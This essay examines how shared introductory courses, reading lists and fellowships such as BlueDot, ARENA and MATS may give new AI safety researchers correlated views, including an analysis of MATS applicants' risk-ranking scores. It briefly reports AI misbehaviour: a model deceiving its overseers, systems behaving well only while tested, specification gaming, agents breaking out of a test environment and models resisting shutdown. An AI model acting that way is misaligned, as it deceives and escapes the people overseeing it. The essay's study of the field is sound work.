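# Shared courses, reading lists and fellowships as a source of correlated views among new AI safety researchers

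## How people enter AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including catastrophe. Its technical branch includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), evaluations (measuring what a model can do and how it behaves) and control (limiting the damage a model could do even if its aims are wrong). Its governance branch works on laws, standards and company policies. The field is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* put it at about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of the 1,100 were technical. These figures cover organisations known for AI safety work, and an academic who works on technical safety objected in the comments that they miss many people elsewhere.

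Newcomers usually enter AI safety research through a series of short programmes run by independent organisations and, more recently, AI companies. Many newcomers take the same introductory course, read overlapping lists of papers and posts, follow the same online forums and train under mentors from the same few employers. These shared influences probably affect what they believe.

### From reading group to job

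Hanne, a hypothetical entrant, is a software engineer worried by some essays she has read about AI. She starts with an open reading group at the local university, then applies for an online course. The most likely provider is BlueDot Impact, which began as a set of reading groups at the University of Cambridge in 2021. The timeline in BlueDot's *About us* lists 400 participants for its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and more than 10,000 by 2026.

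The usual first course is BlueDot's free *AGI Strategy*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The course takes 25 hours, with the same content whether spread over five days or five weeks. For each of the five units, Hanne spends three hours reading and writing, then two hours on a video call with about eight other participants and a facilitator who knows the field. On the course's page, BlueDot gives a slightly higher total of 12,000 people trained.

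Hanne can program, but she has never examined how a language model works internally, so she goes next to a skills bootcamp. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a five-week one in London. It starts with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it) and evaluations, and a final week on a project. ARENA ran its eighth round in May and June 2026, and 26 of the 571 applicants finished it. Participants told the organisers that they learned most about the wider field over shared lunches and dinners, which suggests that the curriculum is not the only influence on their views. If Hanne couldn't leave her job for five weeks, she might choose SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which pairs newcomers with mentors for three-month projects, part-time and remote. SPAR offered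 more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

The next step is a fellowship, a funded training period of usually about three months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. ERA, for example, is a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge with tracks in technical safety, governance and the overlap between them. ERA says it has supported more than 120 early-career researchers through its fellowship and conferences over five years. Its next round will run from January 18 to March 26, 2027.

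MATS, based mainly in Berkeley and London, is much larger. In the cohort described in MATS's *Winter 2023*, 17 mentors took on 58 fellows. By the time of MATS's *Summer 2025*, there were 57 mentors for 98 fellows, and in summer 2026 there were around 100 for around 120. MATS had supported 446 fellows in four years when it advertised the summer 2026 cohort, and it counted 631 alumni when it advertised the winter 2027 round. It has also added an autumn cohort, as part of what it describes as a shift to three fellowships a year.

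The ratio of fellows to mentors has fallen from more than three to about 1.2, so each mentor now shapes a smaller share of each cohort than in 2022. This should make fellows' views more varied if the mentors themselves differ, but the effect is smaller if the added mentors are colleagues of the old ones.

MATS will give each fellow in its winter 2027 round $6,400 a month, housing, meals, travel, money for computing and a research manager. It grants a further six to twelve months to more than 80% of those who ask. When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger résumé and 24 professional connections. These answers come only from alumni who chose to reply, and they cover career benefits, not whether those alumni's beliefs changed.

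AI companies now run their own fellowships. Anthropic's lasts four months and has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 35% of fellows in past cohorts later joined the company to work on safety. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot in April that runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, with OpenAI staff as mentors.

Hanne then looks for a job. Alumni of ARENA have gone on to the MATS, LASR and Pivotal fellowships. They have also taken engineering posts at Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour and abilities, and at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Real careers are rarely this orderly. One participant listed in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, an Oxford mathematics undergraduate, had already worked with Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. The participant spent the fellowship on a project with two people from the AI Security Institute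 and was due to move on to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Someone on this path will have encountered three organisations' views of AI safety before finishing a degree.

### How many people really take the whole route

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) arranges the programmes in a grid with four levels of readiness. Reading groups and self-study are at the bottom, followed by introductory courses, then SPAR, ARENA and ERA, with MATS and the company fellowships at the top. Its author admits that the placements are partly guesswork, and a commenter called it "wild" to put SPAR in the same box as ERA. The author also found that almost half of a collection of rejection letters from more than twenty organisations recommended BlueDot by name. People rejected from quite different programmes therefore often receive the same advice about where to learn the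 basics.

Most AI safety fellows seem to do only one fellowship. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni of nine later-stage fellowships. He found that only 12.4% had done another fellowship first and 11.1% did one afterwards. For MATS, the shares were 15.1% and 6.9%. Clay concluded that fellowships mostly draw people from outside the standard stream. The true share with earlier training is probably higher, because people tend to leave more junior programmes off LinkedIn and the count excludes introductory courses. But even if the share were double, most fellows would have had one fellowship and one main mentor. If these people do think alike, repeated fellowships are unlikely to be the main reason, since courses, reading and forums reach far more of them.

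BlueDot has trained roughly ten times as many people as were counted in AI safety jobs in 2025, so most of its participants cannot hold such jobs. These figures don't show how many people in those jobs took the course. The fellowships are smaller but lead to jobs in the field much more often. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI safety or security. If that rate holds for all 446 fellows it had supported by then, about 335 of them work in the field, which would be 30% of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count. The real share is probably lower, though still large for one programme, because the count was incomplete and the field has since grown.

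### Two readings

Shared courses, reading lists and fellowships may affect entrants' beliefs in either of two ways. On the shared-judgment reading, common training leads entrants to the same conclusions. The alternative, the shared-vocabulary reading, is that training gives them terms and arguments, which they then assess for themselves.

The organisers' statements are consistent with either possibility. BlueDot tells applicants that they will leave "with an opinion on which threats matter", and also that they will meet people who can "pressure-test" their thinking. In 2023, ARENA listed among its three goals helping participants to "inform their own views" about different alignment agendas (rival research programmes). No organiser in this field advertises a course as teaching people to agree with the instructor, but organisers' intentions are weak evidence of how their courses affect participants.

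The interpretations make different predictions, which are easiest to see by asking graduates about threat models. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how AI could cause serious harm, including which step matters most. In one, a terrorist gets a chatbot's help in making a pathogen, and that help is the step that matters most. In another, a company trains a system whose aims differ from what the company wanted, and people lose the ability to correct it. A researcher could ask a hundred graduates to rank a dozen threat models and put a probability on each.

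If graduates share judgments, their rankings and probabilities should cluster more tightly than their own answers did before the course, and more tightly than the answers of equally informed people who came to the subject some other way. If they share only vocabulary, they will all know what "threat model" means and will explain their answers in similar terms, but one will say 2% where another says 60%, and their priorities will differ just as widely.

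Bunching alone doesn't prove that anyone has stopped thinking, because good evidence also makes people agree, as chemists do about the boiling point of water. A wide spread of estimates can also hide a shared oversight. The graduate at 2% and the graduate at 60% may both have considered the same three scenarios and overlooked the same fourth. The answer may also differ from question to question, since people could agree closely on which problems deserve work while disagreeing widely about how likely disaster is.

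Shared courses and reading lists matter to anyone who uses researchers' agreement as a guide, such as a funder who hears the same priority from ten applicants. Their agreement is strong evidence if they reached that view separately. But if they share a source, they may also share its mistakes, and these correlated errors can make their agreement much weaker evidence than ten independent opinions.

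### Four channels

Similar views can arise in at least four ways: through selection, common evidence, deference and common framing. Hanne's discussion group, whose members and reading list are invented, can illustrate all four. On the last evening, four members might each name loss of control over AI as the danger that matters most, having reached that answer in different ways.

Piotr already thought so before he applied. He wanted the course because he had been reading about the subject for two years, and someone who found the whole idea silly would not have spent 25 hours on it. His agreement with the group is a selection effect, meaning that it exists because the people who applied or got in already held the view. Organisers often select for this on purpose. ARENA picks participants partly for how likely they are to pursue AI safety, and advertises in fairly narrow channels to reach people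 who already know something about it. If participants were surveyed only on the last evening, the course would appear to have caused Piotr's opinion, so they need to be surveyed on the first evening too.

Adaeze, a statistician, arrived doubtful. One experiment on the reading list, in which a model deceived the people overseeing it, changed her mind. She and several others in the group studied the method carefully. They were relying on common evidence, and examining evidence this way is how people ought to form beliefs. But if the experimenters had unknowingly nudged the model towards deception in a way that the write-up doesn't reveal, everyone who relied on the result would be wrong at once, however carefully they had read it. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann argue in *Independent Opinions?* (2013) that whether opinions count as independent depends on the causal network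 in which people form them, including the evidence they perceive in common. So Adaeze and a stranger who took the same course in another time zone can hold dependent opinions even if they have never exchanged a word.

Wen has a policy degree and could not follow the technical argument for putting loss of control first. Wen puts it first anyway because the facilitator does, and the facilitator understands the argument and works at a respected organisation. This is deference, which means holding a view because someone trusted holds it, without having assessed the reasons. It is nothing to be ashamed of, and most people form their beliefs about medicine in much the same way. But if the facilitator began to worry more about pathogens, Wen would probably switch too, so a funder should not count theirs as two independent opinions. The facilitator may in turn have picked up the view from a mentor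 some years before.

The hardest case is Luis, a former labour lawyer who distrusts authority and argued with the facilitator every week. The course opened by asking how people might lose control of an AI system, and Luis compared the proposed answers and ranked them using his own judgment. In his old job, he would have started by asking who was going to own the systems and how that would affect everyone else's bargaining power. Nobody raised that question, and he didn't notice. A framing is the choice of concepts and questions used to introduce a problem. People introduced to a problem through the same framing can reason independently and still leave out the same things.

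Programs can start shaping how newcomers see the field before any teaching begins. ERA's call for its January 2027 round describes a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and adds that the next two to three years could be critical. Programs also shape newcomers' views after the course, through the projects they offer. Fellows at MATS apply to a stream, which has one or more mentors "with a shared research agenda". At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas, which fellows choose from and then help shape. This is reasonable, because a beginner with three or four months cannot spend two of them looking for a question. But it means that someone like Luis fits neither reading neatly. He could give a true account of how he reached his ranking, and it would support the shared-vocabulary reading, but it would miss the part of his judgment that he shares with others,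 which lies in the options he never ranked.

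## What the introductory courses and reading lists teach

Several of today's introductory courses derive from one syllabus. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, wrote it for the Cambridge reading groups that became BlueDot, and by late 2021 a single cohort had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators. Ngo kept revising it, and the late-2022 version of his *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* includes optional readings, exercises and discussion prompts as well as the required texts, so it gives a fairly full picture of what entrants studied at the time.

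### A course about misaligned goals

Participants met in groups of four to six for 90 minutes a week, after about two hours of preparation. Week 1 presented the case that machine learning is heading towards AGI. The required texts included Nate Soares's "Four background claims", Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and part of Ngo's own "AGI safety from first principles". Week 2 explained how an AGI might end up with goals nobody wanted. Week 3 covered threat models, and the next three weeks covered remedies: training on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into pieces that people can check, and interpretability. Week 7 covered the mathematical theory of agents, AI governance and careers.

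This order implies a threat model in which a developer trains a very capable system by rewarding it, and the system picks up a goal that differs from the one the developer had in mind. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and with nobody able to switch the system off, a pattern that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. So the system has a reason to behave well while people are testing it, and to stop behaving well once they can no longer intervene. The most important step is the system picking up the wrong goal, and Ngo spent weeks 2 to 6 on that step, its consequences and its remedies.

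Ngo opened week 3 by asking how misaligned AGIs might cause catastrophe. This is narrower than asking how AGI might, because it excludes misuse, such as a dictator using a perfectly obedient AGI. Misuse comes up in a week 7 discussion prompt, where participants say how worried they are about it compared with accidents and structural risks. Ngo sent people who wanted more on governance to a parallel course, so the narrow focus was partly a division of labour between the two courses. But someone who took only the alignment track spent five weeks on misaligned goals before reaching the week 7 prompt.

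The reading also came from rather few people. The required lists contain 36 different pieces, leaving out the optional introduction to machine learning and counting every item where participants could choose among several. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who then ran the Alignment Research Center, is a named author of six, and Ngo wrote three more. If Christiano had a persistent blind spot, participants would have met it in several texts that looked like separate sources.

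The readings included critics, but their place in the syllabus depended on what they criticised. Doubts about particular techniques were required reading. Week 4 ended with Christiano's argument that inferring what people value is too hard for the methods taught that week. Week 5 ended with a report by Beth Barnes and Christiano on a flaw in debate, a method in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. A dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that nobody can find the mistake in it.

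Readings that questioned the premises were optional. The further readings for week 3 included Christiano's reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, on how suddenly AI would take off, and a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a new mode of economic growth is more plausible than an explosion of machine intelligence. Ngo pointed out in notes to the two readings that Christiano and Hanson both still expect enormous acceleration. No reading that week argues that the danger is small. Participants met that possibility mainly through questions. One week 1 prompt was about the most plausible ways in which the hypothesis that AGI will transform the world could be false, and one suggested project was to review the evidence on whether to research alignment at all. A participant later wrote that they wished for more counter-arguments to the classic case, and had heard that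 a group at Stanford had added some to its own version.

### Outer and inner alignment

Week 2 taught the distinction between outer and inner alignment, which alignment researchers still use. Outer alignment means specifying the right goal, so that a system that scored as well as possible on its training signal would do what people want. Inner alignment means getting the system to actually acquire that goal, and either kind of alignment can fail while the other succeeds.

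One of the required readings, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, collects examples of outer failures. In one example, designers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking. This is an outer failure because the arm learned what the designers rewarded, but they had rewarded the wrong thing.

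The example of an inner failure came from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on a video game in which it runs and jumps towards a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The reward was correct this time, because the researchers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it for doing so. But going right had earned just as much reward in training as getting the coin, and the agent had learned to go right. Ngo explained in the notes that this can happen because the reward adjusts the system during training, but the system does not use the reward to choose its actions while it is playing.

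This distinction is useful because someone who missed it might try to fix the game agent by rewriting a reward that was already correct, when it would be better to move the coin around during training. The distinction also fits the shared-vocabulary interpretation, since it leaves open which failure is more likely.

But the pair also affects what participants count as a failure. Both terms describe a system that departs from what its developers intend. In Ngo's first exercise for the week, participants practise sorting failures into these two categories by explaining why Krakovna's agents do not show goal misgeneralisation, another name for inner misalignment. Some failures fit neither category. Under Christiano's definition, which Ngo offered for discussion, an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An AI that helps a general carry out a coup meets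 this definition if the general is its operator. So do two companies' obedient systems that together cause a disaster neither company wanted.

The boxes can even change how people read a text. Christiano's "What failure looks like", a required reading in week 3, tells two stories. In the first, institutions use AI to increase whatever they can measure, until those measurements determine society's direction and nobody can change it. Luis, the labour lawyer, might read that as a story about companies and weak regulators. Ngo introduced it as a threat model about outer misalignment, and the second story as one about inner misalignment. That's fair, since Christiano does worry about training systems on the wrong target. But it also leads the reader to look for a better training signal, when a better regulator might help as much.

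Ngo included some alternatives to the curriculum's main view. One prompt is about what it would mean to align an AI with a group of people, and the further readings for week 3 included Andrew Critch's account of how many interacting systems and failed coordination could lead to catastrophe. A participant with two hours to prepare could easily have skipped both.

### Courses in 2025 and 2026

BlueDot kept running Ngo's course after he stopped revising it. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment* (2023) credits him with the original design, and its first unit still assigned "Four Background Claims" and "AGI Safety From First Principles". In 2025 BlueDot decided to replace its courses because it believed OpenAI's o3 model had shown a shift in the pace of progress. It interviewed more than 50 experts and planned the new courses around "defence in depth", the use of several layers of protection so that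 one failure doesn't lead to disaster.

*AGI Strategy*, the course Hanne took, shows the change. In a version from earlier in 2026, BlueDot Impact had participants survey the threats and then choose one of four to study: concentration of power, gradual disempowerment (people losing influence bit by bit as AI takes over work and decisions), pandemics, or the collapse of critical infrastructure. The newest outline starts with loss of control, followed by authoritarianism and biological misuse. BlueDot's shorter course, *Future of AI*, lists terrorism first, then authoritarianism, then loss of control, so its courses don't all put the same danger first.

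The more specialised *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours. It is closer to Ngo's course because *Unit 1* begins with specification gaming, as in the robot arm example, and reports of recent models doing much the same to earn reward in training. The unit also requires a piece on the risks of many AI systems interacting. *Unit 5* covers coups, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and infrastructure.

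The current course most similar to Ngo's syllabus is MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), an eight-week reading group run by students, with no homework. It covers outer alignment in one week and inner alignment in the next, followed by threat models, which now include bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and gradual disempowerment. The summer version kept this order and changed little apart from the week on interpretability.

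Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco. His textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, opens instead with malicious use, followed by races between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI. Alignment is one section of a chapter on single systems, alongside monitoring and robustness. Later chapters cover safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and law, game theory, and governance. An inexpensive survey could ask students an open-ended question about how AI could go badly wrong. If the argument about boxes is right, those who begin with this book should name more power grabs and races than MIT's students do.

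The computer scientist Boaz Barak taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in autumn 2025. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, his post on the site Windows on Theory, introduces the course with a chart of predictions that range from utopia to catastrophe. An appendix describes nine scenarios, including mass unemployment, digital authoritarianism, and a plateau in which AI changes little. Applicants had to repeat a version of an experiment on emergent misalignment, which occurs when a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated ways.

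In contrast to Barak's range of scenarios, the online school Lens Academy bases its six-week introduction on a single book, according to a participant's *Reflections on Lens Academy*. In the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. The participant liked the "clear intellectual backbone" the book gave the discussions. Lens Academy's founder replied that the book "isn't perfect", that the school's other courses use dozens of resources, and that the introduction will probably add some too.

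| Course | Who designed it | What comes first | What recurs | Room for critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo's curriculum, late 2022 | Richard Ngo | Misaligned goals | Later courses borrowed from it | Required on techniques, optional on premises |
| *AGI Strategy*, 2026 (BlueDot) | BlueDot, after expert interviews | Loss of control, then authoritarianism and biological misuse | Shares titles with the technical course | A part on objections; the earlier version had several readings on the pace of AI |
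| *Technical AI Safety*, 2026 (BlueDot) | BlueDot | Specification gaming and reward hacking | Shares titles with *AGI Strategy*; two come from Ngo | Readings that question particular methods and findings |
| *AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026 (MIT AI Alignment) | A student group | Outer, then inner alignment | Ngo's topics, including goal misgeneralisation and debate | None in the weekly summaries |
| Center for AI Safety textbook | Dan Hendrycks | Malicious use, then AI races | Its own text replaces a reading list | No separate chapter; much from other disciplines |
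| Harvard course, 2025 (Windows on Theory) | Boaz Barak | Nine scenarios; emergent misalignment in the entry task | Research on emergent misalignment | Stagnation is among the scenarios |
| Lens Academy introduction | Lens Academy | AI takeover | One book, by two authors on Ngo's list | Participants write down which claims they doubt |

### How far the lists overlap

This count compares Ngo's late-2022 list with 77 titles from BlueDot's 2026 courses. Of these, 53 come from nine lists in Units 1 to 4 of the earlier 2026 version of *AGI Strategy* and 30 come from the first two units of *Technical AI Safety*, with six appearing in both courses. The count treats required and optional readings alike, includes each repeated title once, and treats a new piece on an old topic as new. It leaves out the later technical units. One of them covers interpretability, where older papers may well still be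 listed, so the full overlap with Ngo's list could be somewhat higher.

Only two of the 77 titles were on Ngo's list. Ajeya Cotra's "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" was optional then and is now required. "What failure looks like", the only one of Ngo's 36 required pieces among the 77, is now optional. Someone who entered the field through BlueDot in 2022 and someone who entered in 2026 may have read almost nothing in common.

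The two current BlueDot courses overlap more with each other. Six of the 30 titles counted from the technical course also appear in the other course, including "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" and two pieces on filtering dangerous material out of training data. Only one of the six, "What is AI alignment?", is required in both.

The texts change quickly, but the order of the argument has changed much less. Ngo's course, MIT AI Alignment's course and both BlueDot courses start with AI's growing power or the trouble it could cause, go on to defences, and finish with what participants could do with their careers. Specification gaming is still near the start of BlueDot's technical course, although BlueDot has replaced Krakovna's article with another explanation of the same idea. A mistake in one text will mostly mislead a few years of cohorts, but a missing topic could stay missing for much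 longer, because people who rewrite a course tend to keep the headings and swap the readings under them.

Other groups also copy these lists. In autumn 2025 TAISI, a student group in Toronto, described its fellowship curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment course. BlueDot was replacing its own courses at about that time, so a copied list can stay in use after the original has been replaced. Later training builds on the same introductory material. The *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* recommends core texts on the assumption that fellows have already taken the alignment course that grew out of Ngo's.

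### Does required reading make shared mistakes likelier?

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people in this field, argues that shared reading makes the field's views more uniform and calls for more intellectual diversity. Its author had noticed that some AI safety people treat outsiders as hardly worth talking to until they have absorbed the basic premises, meaning all of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and some of Yudkowsky. This attitude has a practical reason, since nobody wants to keep explaining why you can't just unplug the machine. But if everyone must more or less accept the same reading to join the field, its members will think more alike than they had to and be more likely to make the same mistakes.

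The post also argues that if a person's first encounter with the subject involved "foom", a sudden leap to superintelligence, the idea may influence their later intuitions even if they reject it. This is the same problem as Luis's. The author thinks it is especially serious in AI safety because nobody has yet thought of most of the ways the future could go. A field in that position needs people to come up with different possibilities as well as argue well about familiar ones.

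The post gives the example of Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who examined the classic arguments that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Garfinkel found that they conflate two jumps, one from today's AI to AGI and another from AGI to something far beyond it. The arguments for the second jump assume the first, which makes the second seem more likely than it should. If AI instead reaches human level gradually, many nearly human-level systems will already be in use by then, and a single system will have less room to leap ahead of the rest.

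The example shows that a community could leave a weak step in an argument unchallenged for years, but not that required reading was the cause. Garfinkel found the flaw by reading the canonical arguments closely, and someone who hadn't read them would have been very unlikely to find it. In week 3, Ngo's later syllabus required Muehlhauser and Salamon's paper on the intelligence explosion, but also Christiano's account of how catastrophe might come before any such explosion.

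The post's author argues that newcomers to AI safety have more reason to start afresh than newcomers to biology or physics, because the field is much younger and has far fewer testable facts. An argument can therefore become part of people's worldview because a blog post made it sound persuasive. The author acknowledges that other sciences do very well without asking newcomers to start afresh. Nobody takes a biologist seriously for quoting Lamarck, and people who derive their own physics from scratch are usually cranks. The author's case for treating AI safety differently was stronger when there were few systems worth testing. Current courses assign experiments on real models, so students can test theories in a way that reading alone does not allow.

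In the comments, one reader pointed out that many leading safety researchers, perhaps most, know Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views and accept only parts of them. Geoffrey Irving, who then led a safety team at DeepMind, doubted that the field was as much of a monoculture as the post suggested, because his own path had been different. He had begun working on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, and he knew of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, but disliked its approach. Irving said he had brought different tools, chiefly a better feel for numerical algorithms and so for how a method should behave when there are finite errors. He thought many of the classic intuitions needed some repair to work in that setting, but that the repair wasn't hard.

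Irving's case counts against the idea that a single canon controls entry to the field, but it is weaker evidence of independent judgment. He said he began thinking about the subject in detail when he began working with others in it, so he had not held settled views for long before he spent months talking to Christiano. When the author asked whether he had met many people with a similar background, he replied that part of his job was making more of them. "AI safety via debate", of which he is the lead author, became required reading in week 5 of Ngo's course, so within a few years the field was teaching newcomers the unusual tools he had brought to it.

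### How courses invite disagreement

Most of the organisers know about this worry. AI Safety USC, a student group at the University of Southern California, says its introductory programme aims to give participants the vocabulary to talk about risks from AI, time to develop their own views "as opposed to deferring to the views of others", and pointers to further resources. The first two goals come close to defining the shared-vocabulary reading. They address deference but not framing, because the group still chooses the topics.

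Assigning critics' work is a more direct remedy. In the earlier 2026 version of *AGI Strategy*, BlueDot required a statement, written jointly by both sides, of the common ground between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. Participants also read about unresolved debates and why people disagree over when powerful AI will arrive. The optional list added a case for waiting decades and an essay on the implausibility of an intelligence explosion. This is far more disagreement than Ngo required, though nearly all of it concerns speed. *The Intelligence Curse* comes close to what Luis would have asked about which harms matter, because it is about what happens to ordinary people's bargaining power once AI can do their work. BlueDot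 listed it as the last optional reading in the last batch on defences.

*Technical AI Safety* teaches people to doubt particular findings. One required reading in *Unit 3* examines whether models that resisted being shut down were trying to preserve themselves or had merely received ambiguous instructions. Adaeze's group needed that kind of scrutiny. Elsewhere in the unit, participants choose one of four AI companies and study how it tests its models. The reading on Anthropic consists of the company's own policies and reports. If a whole cohort depends on a company's account of its own products, its members could easily all make the same mistakes. BlueDot's governance course includes *The Hugging Face Incident and the System Card*, in which participants look for what is played down, vague or missing in such a report.

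Barak's entry task gives students a different kind of protection, because someone who has rerun an experiment depends less on the original write-up than someone who has only read it. A flaw in the shared design would still mislead everyone. Students also presented small experiments in class, including ones that failed. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak acknowledged a potential conflict of interest, since he also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, and said that he was trying to bring in varied speakers. He listed seven confirmed speakers from outside OpenAI, three from Anthropic and one each from METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Google DeepMind. This range keeps OpenAI from setting the whole agenda. But all seven work for AI companies or for organisations that study AI risk, so they are more likely to disagree about methods than about whether the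 subject is worth a career.

Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List*, made for a strategy fellowship, says with unusual frankness that its selection reflects the compiler's "opinionated views of the field" and favours concepts that Redwood's staff regularly use. It then asks readers to consider whether they agree and which predictions in the readings have held up. The list is still one-sided, but it tells readers whose concepts they are learning, which Luis never found out.

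Lens Academy has participants write down what they remember of each chapter, then which claims they doubted and what assumptions they noticed. *AGI Strategy* now has a part called "Examining the objections", followed by the participant's own assessment of the situation. Both come in the fourth of five units, after the race to AGI, the drivers of progress and the pathways to harm. By then, participants have spent three units forming a view that the objections would have to change, and many held part of that view before they started. BlueDot describes the intended applicant as someone who already thinks that the people building AGI lack a serious plan for making it go well. The Lens Academy participant also believed that AI safety was important before joining.

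## Who is selected before and during the fellowships

Most people who take an introductory course are interested in AI safety before they apply. In early 2024, BlueDot followed up with the 342 people it had admitted to its 2022 alignment course, which used Ngo's curriculum. BlueDot judged from their application forms that 18 of them already worked on AI safety when it accepted them. From online searches and a survey of alumni, it counted 123 who by then worked on it more or less full-time.

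BlueDot is modest about the course's role in the rise from 5% to 36%. Of the extra 105 people, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work in the field and had some idea of how to get there. BlueDot credits the course with speeding them up. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan, and BlueDot thinks most of them would not be in the field without the course. So about five in six of the alumni who now work on AI safety were already doing so, or hoping to, before the course began.

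Even the figure of 20 is uncertain, because BlueDot did not compare the later careers of the people it admitted with those of the 108 applicants, out of 450, who received no offer. The study also counted jobs, and someone can want a job in AI safety without having any view about which threat model is right. BlueDot accepted three in four applicants, so most of the selection happened when people chose to apply to an eight-week course on a subject that few had heard of.

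### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

Fellowships reject far more people. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. In stage 1, a language model screened out people who clearly fell short, and 1,991 passed. In stage 2, language models scored each applicant's materials against set criteria, which cut the number to 804. Those people then applied to particular streams, and the mentors in each stream ranked the applicants they wanted. A total of 189 people appeared on at least one stream's list. MATS made offers to 126 of them and waitlisted the other 63.

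In stage 2, MATS scored applicants to empirical research, by far the most popular track, 50% on research skill, 35% on technical ability and 15% on soft skills. It then adjusted the research score for relevance. Applicants kept their full research score if their experience matched the streams they wanted, 85% of it if their experience was adjacent and 60% if it was distant, so an excellent researcher from a distant field could lose a fifth of the maximum total. This is a sensible way to find people who can be useful within three months, but it also favours people who have already spent time around the field and its ideas.

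### The score for ranking risks

MATS also asked applicants to rank a set of AI risks, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference ordering. It treated the ranking as part of an applicant's theory of change, their account of how their work would reduce the risk. According to MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, the aim was to learn whether applicants were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". This is an odd test of motives, since someone can care a great deal about AI risks and still rank them differently. But it is a rare measurement of how closely people's views matched a fixed standard before the fellowship began.

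MATS divided the applicants into fifths by score. The last column below multiplies the number in each fifth by the share that mentors ranked.

| Applicants by score | Number | Mean score | Share that a stream ranked | Implied number ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 449 | 40.5 | 3.8% | 17 |
| Second fifth | 438 | 57.9 | 5.3% | 23 |
| Middle fifth | 440 | 69.7 | 8.4% | 37 |
| Fourth fifth | 449 | 81.2 | 10.5% | 47 |
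| Highest fifth | 423 | 94.8 | 15.1% | 64 |

An applicant in the highest fifth was about four times as likely to be on a stream's list as one in the lowest. MATS summarizes the relationship with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom at least one stream ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect. The risk score's AUC was 0.646 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.688).

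MATS ran the same test on the number of kinds of AI safety involvement, such as courses and research programmes, that people had ticked on the form. The AUC was 0.525, barely better than chance. Years of involvement did a little better, at 0.597. So MATS wasn't simply picking the people who had done the most safety programmes. The count is crude, though, because a serious research project and a weekend course each add one tick.

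We can use the table to estimate how much agreement selection produced. The mean score of all applicants was 68.6. If the people whom mentors ranked were typical of their fifths, their mean score was 77.0, which is 8.4 points higher, before MATS had taught them anything. As with Piotr, someone who surveyed the fellows only at the end could mistake this gap for a teaching effect, meaning a change in belief that a course, mentor or reading causes.

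Selection moved the average score much more than it narrowed the spread. About 40 of the 188 people in the last column came from the two lowest fifths, and the standard deviation of the scores, estimated from the fifths, fell only from about 19 to 17. This probably understates how much the rankings converged, because two people who score 95 must have similar lists, while two who score 40 can depart from the reference in quite different ways. Still, a cohort chosen like this would contain many people who disagreed with the reference ordering.

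Much of the selection may also have happened before anyone applied. Many common ways of scoring a ranking give a random order 50 on average. If MATS's score works like that, the applicants were already nearly 19 points above chance, more than twice the increase from MATS's own choices.

### Does a high score mean agreement?

The largest gap in this evidence is that MATS's analysis does not give the reference ordering. If the ordering put loss of control first and concentration of power near the bottom, Luis, who worries about who will own the systems, would score badly for holding a view that many informed people share. But if it only put catastrophes above minor nuisances, people from rival schools of thought could all score well, and low scores would mostly go to applicants who knew nothing about the subject or had rushed the form.

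The risk score may also partly measure ability. Better researchers tend to read more and fill in forms more carefully, so mentors could favour high scorers without caring how they ranked the risks. MATS's *A1 — Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.712 for the stage 2 skills score across all tracks, so the skills score predicted success better than the risk score did. MATS does not report a comparison of applicants who were equally skilled but ranked the risks differently, which would be needed to separate the two explanations.

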